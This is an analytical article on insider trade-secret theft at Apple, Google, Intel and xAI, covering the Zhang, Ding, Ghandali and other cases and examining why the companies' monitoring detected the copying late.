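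An analyst who saw an alert on the Saturday night might still have dismissed it. Zhang had permission to use the databases and was about to return from a month's leave, so he could have been catching up. Before his leave, he had also been negotiating a transfer to another secret research programme at Apple, which might have explained an interest in unfamiliar documents. Proudfoot calls the activity unusual in light of the resignation, but nobody at Apple appears to have known about the resignation until Monday.

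Zhang admitted that colleagues had shown him a proprietary chip while he was on campus that Saturday evening. Proudfoot doesn't say whether they knew he was on leave or whether they told anyone about the visit.

### What Apple learned only from the interview

The review gave Apple enough evidence to question Zhang. Database logs could show that he had downloaded documents, and cameras had filmed him entering the hardware and software laboratories and leaving with a keyboard, some cables and a large box. But Apple's staff still didn't know that he had moved files to a computer outside the company's control.

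The security lawyer and a representative from employee relations interviewed Zhang on 2 May. Proudfoot gives that date when he introduces the interview but later calls it "the May 1 interview". This is probably a slip, because he also writes that Zhang did not agree to come back until the evening of 1 May.

Zhang at first denied that he had been on campus during his leave or had taken Apple's property. When the interviewers told him they knew he had been there on 28 April, he withdrew the denial. He also admitted taking data from the databases, sending it to his wife's laptop over AirDrop, and removing two circuit boards and a Linux server from the hardware laboratory. The record of the visit was useful mainly because it let the interviewers show that he was lying, after which he admitted well beyond what they had put to him.

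Zhang left the campus and returned in less than an hour with the laptop, the server and the boards. The interviewers looked through the laptop in front of him and found a folder called "RECENT" with about 40 GB of data. The laptop's event logs showed AirDrop activity on 29 and 30 April. With his consent, Apple kept the laptop for a fuller search.

Apple's forensic team later judged about 60% of the data on the laptop "highly problematic". Hearing (2022), in *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee*, and 林 (2026), in *AirDrop偷走機密 蘋果造車洩密案*, both put the amount at 24 GB. That is 60% of 40 GB, but Proudfoot gives 40 GB as the size of a single folder, while his 60% refers to the whole laptop. The true amount could therefore be different, and Apple was still evaluating the files when he wrote.

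The date Zhang took the hardware is also uncertain. He said he removed it before his leave began, because he thought it might help him in the new position he was seeking at Apple. If so, the boards and server were missing for at least 32 days before Apple found out, and Proudfoot reports no sign that anyone noticed earlier. But Proudfoot also writes that Zhang removed the Apple property during his leave, and he doesn't say what was in the large box. Hearing reported that cameras had captured the theft of the boards and server, which would put it on 28 April.

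Apple's detection delay depends on when the theft began. The log review came three days after the Saturday downloads. But if Zhang told the truth about the hardware, the theft began over a month before Apple discovered any of it, and Apple could not have detected that part from its network logs because he carried the equipment out.

Speed mattered most for obtaining Zhang's wife's laptop, because he could have reformatted it, as Levandowski did with his work laptop before he left Google. Apple obtained it three days after the first AirDrop transfer, with its event logs and the copied files still on it. Apple had no power to seize a family computer, and the FBI didn't have a warrant for another seven weeks.

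The quick recovery therefore depended on Zhang's cooperation, since he could have refused to come back or to hand over the laptop. After admitting what was on it, he also had it to himself while he brought it back. He told Apple that he hadn't sent the data anywhere else, but Proudfoot doesn't report that the forensic team confirmed this.

### Apple's access controls

Apple had restricted the project well before Zhang resigned. An employee needed "disclosure", the company's term for permission to receive information about a secret project. Someone who already had disclosure sponsored the employee and gave a business reason, and an administrator approved or refused the request. Apple kept a record of every disclosure.

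Apple had admitted about 5,000 people in this way, just under 4% of its full-time staff, but only the smaller group of about 2,700 could use the confidential databases. To do so, they had to connect through Apple's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that required a company account.

Most disclosed employees had to request database access separately, but Apple waived that step for "core" employees, including Zhang, who worked full time on the project. The exemption was sensible, since he needed the documents to design circuit boards, but it also meant he faced one fewer check before getting broad access to the secrets.

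Zhang had also promised to keep the project secret. He signed an intellectual property agreement in October 2015 and attended secrecy training in his first week. The trainers told employees not to share project information with family members or store Apple's intellectual property on devices outside their personal control. He also took annual courses on handling confidential material. When he resigned, Apple's staff reminded him of the rules and he said he would comply, although the files were already on his wife's laptop.

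None of this stopped him, but the agreement and training made it hard for him to claim later that he thought he could take the files home.

### From the search warrant to the sentence

On 22 June 2018, 51 days after the interview, a federal magistrate judge authorised the FBI to search Zhang's home and to seize the laptop from Apple. Proudfoot does not say when Apple first contacted the FBI, so it's unclear how much of the delay was due to Apple.

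Agents searched the home on 27 June. Zhang told them he had copied the files to his wife's laptop for later use because he would have to return his Apple laptop when he resigned. He had given Apple a less straightforward explanation, that he was interested in platforms. Agents also found a laptop at the bottom of a laundry hamper. Prosecutors alleged that it held trade secrets from his previous employer, the chip company Marvell, according to Reuters' *Apple has 'deep concerns' that ex-employees accused of theft will flee* (2019).

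By then Zhang had been working for XMotors for more than seven weeks. Caixin Global's *Chinese Employer Cooperating in FBI Investigation of Ex-Apple Worker* (2018) reports that, according to Xiaopeng, Zhang joined in early May and signed an intellectual property agreement on his first day. The company said it sealed his computer and office equipment after learning of the investigation on 27 June. Apple had recovered its hardware and one set of files before he started, but it could not recover what he remembered or any copies it didn't know about.

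XMotors dismissed Zhang and said there was no indication that he had ever passed it sensitive information from Apple, The Asian Age's *XMotors* reported. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but prosecutors charged Zhang only with taking a document, not with delivering it to anyone. In 2022 XPeng said it had not been involved in the later American investigation, according to Shine's *XPeng denies involvement in theft of Apple trade secrets*. If so, investigators may never have examined the equipment it sealed.

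On 7 July the FBI learned that Zhang had bought a last-minute ticket to China for that day. Agents arrested him at San Jose airport after he passed through security. The ticket was round-trip, which fits a family visit at least as well as an escape, although he could have bought the return flight to avoid suspicion. A prosecutor later told the court that Zhang's wife had described an attempt to flee to Canada when agents searched their home.

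A grand jury indicted Zhang on 12 July on one count of trade-secret theft. The count covered only one document from the laptop, a 25-page file with schematics for one of the project's circuit boards. A notice printed on the drawings prohibited copying them or disclosing their contents. Because the charge was limited to one clearly marked document, prosecutors did not have to prove that every downloaded file was a trade secret.

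Zhang pleaded not guilty and was released on a $300,000 bond with GPS monitoring. In December 2019 his lawyer, Daniel Olmos, asked Judge Edward Davila to end the monitoring, arguing that "this is not an espionage case". Apple told the court it had "deep concerns" that Zhang would not stay for the trial. Davila kept the monitoring in place and noted that Zhang had tried to leave the country, according to iMore's *Engineer who stole Apple car secrets must remain electronically monitored*.

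Zhang changed his plea to guilty on 22 August 2022. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022) show that Davila ordered the plea agreement sealed, so its terms are not public.

Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, arguing that this would deter other Silicon Valley employees, according to Law360's *USA v. Zhang*. On 5 February 2024 Davila sentenced him to 120 days and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $146,984 in restitution. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024) also record a reduction the government had requested under section 5K1.1 of the sentencing guidelines, which allows lower sentences for defendants who give substantial help in investigating or prosecuting someone else. The minutes don't identify whom Zhang helped to investigate, or how.

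The judge also ordered him to forfeit seized items, including two Apple laptops, Marvell papers and "Apple Confidential Titan documents". The forfeiture list doesn't show where agents found each item. If the Titan documents came from his home, Apple had not recovered everything in May 2018, and its review of database activity might not have revealed papers that he had carried out.

Zhang was sentenced almost six years after the downloads. Three weeks later, on 27 February 2024, Apple told its staff it was cancelling the car project.

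## Google: Linwei Ding's year of uploads of AI chip and data-centre secrets

Google had firmer grounds for checking Linwei Ding's activity than Apple, which began checking Zhang's because his supervisor disliked his answers. On 8 December 2023, a Google investigator questioned Ding about 66 files he had copied to a personal account six days earlier. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, somebody outside Google reported that Ding was running a start-up in China. The company then checked the rest of his history for the first time and found more than a thousand earlier uploads, the oldest from 21 May 2022.

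### The job search and the uploads

Ding, a Chinese citizen, worked for the chip companies Marvell and Cadence before he joined Google in May 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs) run efficiently in Google's data centres. Many companies use these chips to train AI models. Google gave him access to the confidential documents he needed for this work.

In August 2020 Ding began talking to a recruiter in China, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covered his trial. From 2021 to early 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with six Chinese companies. One turned him down because he had too little experience developing GPUs. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young software company, and the two men spoke by video in May.

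On 21 May Ding converted 129 of his notes into PDFs and uploaded them from his work laptop to a personal account. He uploaded more in June and July, for a total of nearly 600 documents. Prosecutors later identified 55 of them as trade secrets. In June Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800.

In August Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Moma, Google's internal website, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied that they covered the documents but that, after he left the job, they would not cover what he knew. This was too optimistic, since facts an employee has memorised can also be trade secrets. His reply makes it harder to believe that he thought he was free to copy the documents.

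Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, and from December he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. He uploaded a second batch of files in 2023, around the time he was setting up his own company. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that prosecutors told the jury he uploaded more Google documents when investors wanted more technical detail. One investment firm complained that spring that the pitch left out many technical points, but this may have been after the last upload.

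Ding left Rongshu in late April. By 30 May he was acting as chief executive of Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for running thousands of AI chips as one computer. He did not tell Google about either company, although his employment agreement barred outside work related to Google's business.

### What the files described and how many there were

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and has used them to train its Gemini models. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories:

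- the internal specifications of the TPU's main components, including the core that does most of the calculation and the links between chips
- the design and performance of TPU chips and the machines built around them
- the software that shares work among connected TPUs
- the design of Google's GPU machines
- the software that shares work among connected GPUs
- a chip on Google's SmartNIC, a custom network card that moves data quickly between servers
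- the networking software for the SmartNIC

The first indictment, from March 2024, had only four counts. One concerned Google's Cluster Management System, which assigns computing jobs to the chips in a data centre. The 2025 list has no category of that name, although Zhisuan was proposing to build such a system. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

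Published accounts give very different figures for what Ding took, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the personal account | Indictment of March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | The same, in a later count | Indictment of February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything Ding uploaded in 2022 and 2023, according to prosecutors | Trial |
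| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The documents that prosecutors called trade secrets | Trial |
| More than 2,000 pages | Almost certainly the same 105 documents | Justice Department's announcement of the verdict |

The trial totals come from Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, except for the 2,425 pages, which come from The Wire China. The FBI obtained the contents of the account in January 2024, before either indictment, so the rise from 500 to 1,000 files probably reflects a fuller count of the same files. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) mentions "14,000 files", but this should be pages.

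The end dates differ for a similar reason. Ding last uploaded confidential material on 2 May 2023, but the charges cover only 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023. That range presumably covers the alleged trade secrets, which would explain why the U.S. Department of Justice wrote after the verdict that the theft ended in about April. Bloomberg Government's report of the closing arguments describes 18 months of copying up to April 2023, which may include time when Ding was pasting documents into his notes but not yet uploading them.

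Counting from the first date in the charges instead of the first upload shortens the detection delay only slightly, from 587 days to 576.

### How the uploads got past Google's monitoring

Google required every device to identify itself before connecting to its network. Its data-loss prevention system recorded some of the transfers that followed, but prosecutors described the system in only one sentence of each indictment and didn't explain what would trigger an alert.

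Google's security staff told the jury that a logging system called Santa captures about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity. Software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices records another six million events a day. At that rate, the tracking software would have recorded about two billion events between Ding's first and last uploads. If each of his files produced one event, they made up about one in every 1.7 million. Nobody could have found them by reading the entries, so Google needed a rule to pick them out.

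Ding made that harder by pasting text and screenshots from Moma into Apple Notes and uploading the notes as PDFs. Matt Linton, a member of the security team that investigated him, testified that this was "stripping away contextual information that WebProtect would rely on to flag activity". WebProtect is one of Google's monitoring tools. The missing information included a document's authors and the internal folder it came from. Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, reported similar testimony from a Google security manager, probably Linton.

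A document in a company's storage system usually comes with a record of who wrote it, where it belongs and how sensitive it is. If an employee downloads the document and uploads it elsewhere, monitoring software may be able to recognise it from that record. But if the employee copies the text into a new note and makes a PDF of the note, the record is not carried over. The files Ding uploaded may therefore have had nothing attached that linked them to the Google documents they came from.

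Software could still examine the contents of Ding's PDFs, but these included 4,374 screenshots. A program that searches for words such as "confidential" will miss them in a screenshot unless it first converts the image to text.

But the disguise was far from complete. Many of the file names matched Google's internal codenames for its most advanced AI chips, which investigators noticed when they finally read the logs. A rule that flagged those codenames in uploads to personal accounts might have caught Ding on the first day. It would also have flagged engineers who innocently saved a to-do list, but probably few, because most people have little reason to send such files to a personal account. Google may not have had such a rule, or its rule may have failed.

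Prosecutors said Ding copied and pasted to bypass the monitoring. His lawyers said he was only keeping notes to help him remember his work. He had filled the app with notes since his first day at Google, including a summary of a self-help book, so the habit may have begun innocently and only later become a good way to hide what he was taking. Exporting 129 notes on one day, in the same month as his call with Yuan, is much harder to explain innocently.

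Ding uploaded files in bursts, so a rule that counted files sent to personal accounts could have flagged the 129 he uploaded in one day. Such a rule might have missed steady copying at his average rate over the whole period, about 25 files a week.

Google missed other signs after the uploads stopped. In 2023 Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains start-up founders and buys stakes in their companies. On 19 August he uploaded a product video from his work computer to his personal account and made it viewable to anyone with the link. Prosecutors said the video showed Google's technology. Three days after the upload, Google's logs recorded a MiraclePlus executive opening it.

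MiraclePlus also wanted references. Ding named a Google vice-president he had never met and gave an email address that, according to prosecutors, Ding had created. When an intern at MiraclePlus asked the supposed vice-president for a call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program called Voicemod to his work laptop. It isn't clear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

### December 2023, day by day

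On 24 November Ding presented Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing. One slide read "We developed Google's tens-of-thousands of cards compute platform". (A card is a circuit board that carries an AI chip.) The next day MiraclePlus published a summary of the event with a biography of Ding that mentioned his work at Google.

The table combines the dates in the indictments with details from the trial that The Wire China reported.

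| Date | Ding | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2023 | Uploads 66 files to a second personal account while in China | |
| 4 and 6 December | A colleague scans his badge at his office in California | |
| 8 December | The colleague scans the badge again; Ding denies planning to leave and signs an affidavit | Questions him by video and closes the case |
| 14 December | Books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | |
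| 26 December | Resigns by email, with 5 January as his last day | |
| 28 December | Tries to open many internal documents, including some that are closed to him | Receives a tip at night and suspends his network access an hour later |
| 29 December | Tries to log in at the office, then deletes PDFs from his laptop | Locks the laptop, finds the earlier uploads and checks camera footage |
| 4 January 2024 | | Collects his laptop and phone from his home |
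| 5 January | | Refers the case to the FBI |
| 6 January | | |

On 6 January the FBI searched Ding's home, a day before his flight.

Prosecutors wrote in the indictments that Google discovered the presentation "on or about" 29 December. The Wire China gives that date in one place, but in its detailed account the tip arrived late on the 28th. The two dates could refer to the same moment, because the evening of 28 December in California was already 29 December in Coordinated Universal Time, which many computer logs use.

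#### The interview

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, called Ding at 9 a.m. Pacific time on 8 December, when it was 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that "the room was very dark" and that Ding was putting on his glasses and looked slightly dishevelled. He had the impression that Ding was not in the office.

Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work at Google, and that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He then signed what Google called a "self-deletion affidavit". In it, he stated that he had searched all his devices, accounts and documents for non-public information from his job and had permanently deleted or destroyed every copy.

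This was false, because the earlier files were still in his first account. According to the Justice Department, he then downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so after 12 December and after he had signed the affidavit. Google's monitoring had no obvious way to detect the download, because the files were moving from a private account to a private computer.

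#### The tip

No one has publicly identified the person who told Google about the Beijing presentation. Security staff suspended Ding's network access on the night of the tip but did not lock his laptop. At about 7:30 the next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. About half an hour later he deleted the PDFs in bulk, emptied the trash and removed Voicemod. Google locked the laptop about half an hour after that.

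The evidence survived Ding's deletions because there were records elsewhere, as it had when Levandowski reformatted his laptop. Activity logs from Ding's laptop recorded the deletions, Google already had a history of his uploads, and the FBI found the files in his personal account two weeks later.

### Why the first inquiry stopped at 66 files

Ding had uploaded almost twice as many files on 21 May 2022 as in the December batch, so the size of that batch cannot explain why Google noticed it. Some of the 66 December files contained information about Google employees, which made security staff worry that he planned to start a new job and recruit his colleagues. The files may also have kept the identifying details that his notes had lost, but neither the indictments nor the reported testimony shows whether they did.

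That worry seems to have shaped the interview. Fuller asked whether Ding was leaving, and Ding had a plausible explanation for the files. The affidavit covered every device and account Ding used, so Google did consider that he might have other material. But it relied on him to search for it instead of searching its own records of his uploads. Those records were available on 8 December, and when Google searched them three weeks later, it found the earlier uploads on or about the same day.

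Fuller may have had good reasons for not looking. Google has six million uploads and downloads to monitor each day, so it probably deals with many employees who have saved something they shouldn't have, and reading months of history for each of them would be slow and intrusive. The published accounts of his testimony do not include his reason for closing the case.

Still, a quick check of Ding's location would have given Fuller reason to go further. Ding had lent his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it occasionally so that he would seem to be at work. She did so on 8 December, the day Fuller got the impression that Ding was somewhere else. The mismatch between Ding's badge and his network connection should have triggered Google's "Impossible Location Signal" alert. The Wire China reported that Google failed to flag the discrepancy, although the laptop's IP address should have shown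 that Ding was in China.

The system may have failed because Ding concealed his IP address, or because he did not connect close enough in time to the badge scans. Google also automatically limited network access for employees who travelled to China, yet Ding uploaded the 66 files from its network while he was there. Either the limits still allowed such uploads or Google's systems did not detect that he was in China.

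The intern testified that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office in 2023. If so, an employee who was merely working from home could have produced the same mismatch as Ding, and analysts would have had reason to treat such alerts as false positives. Google discovered that someone else had used Ding's badge only when investigators watched the camera footage on or about 29 December.

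MiraclePlus's biography of Ding had been public for 13 days when Fuller interviewed him. A search for Ding's name in Chinese might have found it, but an investigator worried about 66 files would have had no particular reason to run one.

Ding's resignation gave Google another chance to discover the uploads. On 26 December he told his manager he was leaving, 18 days after he had assured Fuller that he was not. This suggested that he had lied in the interview, but there is no public sign that anyone reopened the case before the tip two days later. His manager may not have known about the interview, and Google might have planned to review his activity before his last day on 5 January.

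A full search on 8 December would have reduced the detection delay by only 21 days, to 566, and could not have prevented the uploads, which had ended seven months earlier. It might have let investigators secure the personal account before Ding copied its contents to his own computer. But Ding was in China at the time and had messaged a colleague that he "won't dare go back to the U.S. for some time". If Fuller had confronted him with a thousand files, Ding might have stayed there. Google would have done better to search first and not tell him what it found.

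Nicholas Eftimiades, a former U.S. defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's handling of the insider threat was "horrific". He was judging it from outside, and the trial showed that Ding's method had weakened one of Google's tools. The weakened tool is a reasonable excuse for missing the uploads in 2022, but a much weaker one for December 2023, when Google already suspected him and a search of his history was enough to find the uploads.

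### Were the documents trade secrets?

Ding did not dispute copying the documents. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, partly because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. They said other documents had a notice they didn't need, and one of the lawyers, Lora Krsulich, gave the example of a cartoon labelled "Confidential". Her colleague Grant Fondo told the jury that "no one seemed to know what the system was".

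This is hard to reconcile with the indictments, in which prosecutors wrote that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs required them. The prosecution could still succeed, since the law requires only reasonable measures and Google had other protections. But the complaint about labels may help explain why Google failed to detect the uploads. A DLP rule that looks for a confidentiality label will miss a sensitive document without one, and if harmless cartoons carry the label, analysts will take it less seriously.

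The lawyers also argued that Google had already published some of the technology in patents, and that the rest had little value without the infrastructure on which Google had spent billions of dollars. Krsulich compared the documents to a single piece of a complex puzzle. Steve Novak, an engineer who testified for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate all or part of Google's system, but he accepted that competitors would value some of the information (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*). That concession hurt the defence, because information can be a trade secret even if it isn't enough to rebuild a whole product.

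Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. They offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading. Fondo emphasized this in his closing argument, but the theft charges depended on what Ding intended, whether or not he succeeded.

The jurors had to mark which documents they considered stolen trade secrets. On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, they found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. They told Miller that they based their decision on the kind of information he had taken and how he had taken it (Miller, 2026, *US jurors convict former Google engineer based on data taken*). The copying and pasting that had helped him avoid detection therefore seems to have counted against him in court.

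Ding told the FBI during the search of his home that he took confidential material only as notes for his career, but the jury never heard this. Agents had broken down his door at 6 a.m., handcuffed him, and then interviewed him without reading him his rights. The judge excluded the interview because Ding could not reasonably have believed he was free to leave. This made Google's records and the contents of Ding's accounts more important to the prosecution.

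### The acquittal, the sentence and the sanctions

Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to acquit him or order a new trial. On 29 June 2026 Chhabria denied both requests on the theft counts but postponed his decision on whether Ding had meant to benefit China's government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The dates of the uploads were a serious problem for the espionage charges. Ding had finished uploading by May 2023, but the evidence connecting him with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn, when he discussed investment with a state-owned company in Shanghai, listed state-controlled organisations as prospective customers and applied to the city's talent programme. At one hearing Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer from those dealings what Ding had intended in the spring.

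Prosecutors argued that the downloads of December 2023 were a second theft, committed when Ding was already courting the government. Chhabria doubted this because he could not see how transferring "the stuff he already stole" to another device amounted to a new theft, Courthouse News reported. Google's logs had helped convict Ding of theft, but the precise upload dates they recorded also helped his defence against the espionage charges.

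On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. The judge found no indication that, even in the autumn of 2023, Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give it trade secrets. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reported that before sentencing, Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported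 a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reported $25,000.

On 19 October the U.S. State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities connected with MiraclePlus. It acted under a law signed in January 2023 that requires sanctions on foreign persons who take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions do not cover Rongshu, the company that courted Ding when the uploads began.

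MiraclePlus is a slightly awkward target for sanctions, since prosecutors had alleged that Ding deceived it as well as Google, with the false reference and the video of Google's technology. But the law also covers those who benefit from a theft, and MiraclePlus had acquired 7% of Zhisuan. Ding was appealing his conviction when the government announced the sanctions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

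## Later trade-secret cases at technology companies

Levandowski, Zhang and Ding had all begun copying files by mid-2022, and companies have had time to improve their monitoring since. Five more cases, brought in 2025 or 2026, give some idea of whether monitoring has improved. The accounts of what the employees did in these five cases are allegations by their former employers or by prosecutors.

| Employer and employee | First known taking | How the company found out | Detection delay | What the company did next |
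|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel: Jinfeng Luo | 28 July 2025 | Detected the transfer internally | At most 34 days | Tried to contact him, then sued |
| xAI: Xuechen Li | 25 July 2025 | Staff reviewed security logs | 17 days | Sent a demand letter the same day, then sued |
| Google: Samaneh Ghandali | August 2021 | Software detected uploads | About 23 months | Interviewed her, cut off her access and dismissed her |
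| Apple: Di Liu | 12 November 2024 | Staff examined his work laptop | At most 224 days | Sued |
| Apple: Chang Liu | 9 February 2026 | Staff investigated messages to a colleague | At most 151 days | Ended his access and sued |

"At most" means that the company's discovery date isn't public, so the count runs to the first date by which it must have known.

### A blocked transfer at Intel

On 7 July 2025 Intel told Luo, a software engineer in Seattle, that his job would end on 31 July. On 23 July he tried to copy files from his work laptop to an external hard drive, but Intel's security controls blocked the transfer, Cyber Security News reported. The public record of the three earlier thefts doesn't show software blocking a copy as it happened.

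The block delayed the loss by only five days. On 28 July Luo connected a network-attached storage (NAS) device, a small file server, and this time the copying worked. By 31 July he had taken about 18,000 files, some labelled "Intel Top Secret", according to Canby First's *Ex-Intel Engineer Accused of Stealing Thousands of Confidential Files*. Intel's reason for blocking one device and not the other isn't public. Perhaps its rule covered USB drives, whereas a NAS device usually connects over a network.

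It's also unclear whether the first attempt alerted anyone. ITPro's *Laid off Intel engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files* states that the attempt didn't raise suspicion, while Canby First reported that Intel's security systems had detected the hard drive. Both could be true if the software blocked and logged the attempt but nobody followed up. Luo evidently kept his access to the files.

Intel's analysts may have had a great many copying attempts to judge that year, because the company expected to cut about 25,000 jobs and people who lose their jobs also copy family photos and payslips. This may have made it harder to pick out what looks like a strong warning, an attempt to copy company files to a personal drive eight days before a forced departure.

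A block also shows the employee which copying method is blocked. If the software had silently alerted a person instead, Intel might have been able to suspend Luo's account before he tried another device. However, a silent alert would have allowed the first copy, and would have been worse than a block if nobody had read it.

Intel detected the second transfer, but it isn't clear whether software or a person noticed it. PC Gamer's *Intel is suing an ex-employee of 11 years* reported that the transfer led to an investigation and that Intel tried to reach Luo several times from August. Intel says he refused to respond. It sued him on 31 October, 95 days after the copying began, according to Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025).

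### A routine log review at xAI

Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped train its chatbot, Grok. In *X.AI Corp. v. Xuechen Li* (2025), the company alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI, a direct competitor, and left on 1 August.

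xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August during "a routine review of logs" from software designed to detect and prevent such transfers. If so, staff found the theft by reading logs without waiting for a resignation or a tip to make them suspicious. Li had deleted his browser history and system logs, renamed the files and compressed them before uploading, but the security software's own record survived.

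A company has some reason to call such a review routine, since regular checks help show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. Li had also resigned two weeks earlier, which could have put him on a list of people to check. But xAI wrote that it had let him leave "without any further investigation", relying on a certificate he signed on his last day stating that he had returned everything. This awkward admission makes a special check on Li less likely. A log review on the day he resigned could have found the copying after three days instead of 17.

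xAI discovered the theft eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI, but that didn't get the files back. That day, xAI emailed him a demand letter, and he changed the password of the account that held the files. He and a criminal defence lawyer then met the company's lawyers. xAI says he admitted, orally and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and covered his tracks. He handed over two laptops and a phone and signed an agreement to let experts search his accounts, but said he could not remember the new password, which he had set a week earlier.

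xAI sued on 28 August. Li did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues engineer for allegedly taking secrets to OpenAI* (2025). The company did not claim that he ever started work at OpenAI, as Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* pointed out. It sued OpenAI separately, and in June 2026 a judge dismissed that case for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. As in Waymo's case against Uber, the logs were much better evidence of copying than of what a competitor did with the files.

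### Two sisters at Google

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, a hardware engineer who had worked on the security of Google's Tensor phone chips, along with her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, and her sister Soroor, a former Google intern. Khosravi worked for another chip company, listed in the indictment as "Company 2", which made the Snapdragon chips, a Qualcomm brand.

The alleged copying overlapped in time with Ding's. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *United States of America v. Samaneh Ghandali et al* (2026), Samaneh sent more than 300 Google files to a foreign messaging service between about August 2021 and July 2023, putting them in channels with names such as "Samaneh's Project" and "Soroor's Project". She sent about three files a week on average, far too few to trigger most volume rules. Prosecutors wrote that Google's DLP systems logged transfers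 to this service.

#### The first detection

Google could have found the uploads more than a year earlier than it did. In June 2022, around the end of Soroor's internship, its security systems detected that she had downloaded internal files to a personal USB drive. On or about 7 June she signed an affidavit stating that she had searched all her devices and accounts, deleted any Google material and sent nothing to anyone outside the company.

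Prosecutors say she had in fact sent more than 35 files to the messaging service since March. The indictment doesn't mention whether Google searched her other transfers at the time. If Google had searched them and found those files, it might also have checked the sister who lived with her and had recommended her for the job. Samaneh uploaded more files on 14 July 2022, five weeks after the affidavit, and continued for another year.

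#### The second detection

Google's systems detected Samaneh's uploads in July 2023. She had uploaded a new batch of files between 12 and 25 July, and a Google investigator interviewed her on or about the 27th. If one of those files set off an alert, Google reacted within about two weeks. But her first upload was in August 2021, so detection took between 669 and 725 days, depending on the exact dates in the two months. Prosecutors don't specify when Google discovered that the uploads went back to 2021, so the delay could be longer.

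Google cut off Samaneh's access, and on 18 August she too signed an affidavit, in which she admitted the uploads but said she had shared the files with nobody. Google dismissed her in September. Ding signed his affidavit that December. Within 18 months, Google had taken written assurances from three people who, according to prosecutors, were still hiding files.

Cutting off her access stopped the uploads but did not recover what she had taken. On the day she signed, someone used a laptop linked to the couple to look up how to delete the messaging service and how long a phone company keeps messages. Five days later, someone opened Google files on the same laptop.

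#### Photographs of screens

Photographs of Khosravi's work screens, showing his employer's confidential documents, also began to appear on Samaneh's iPhone. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, someone used the phone to take about 24 more. In March 2024 the FBI searched their home and found a laptop containing more than 800 photographs of material from Google and Company 2.

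The couple may have learned from being caught at Google to use a method that DLP software can't detect. Company 2 might still have noticed where Khosravi was logging in from. Prosecutors say he opened or downloaded its confidential files while he was in Iran, where company policy banned any access, and that its DLP systems tracked the IP addresses employees used to log in. A rule to flag logins from a banned country would be simple to write, but he could have hidden his location, and the indictment doesn't mention an alert.

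Prosecutors also say that Google's files were on Khosravi's work laptop at Company 2 and on Soroor's at the company she joined after Google. DLP software mainly monitors what leaves a company, so it might not detect another firm's secrets coming in. Having such files can expose an employer to a lawsuit like Waymo's against Uber.

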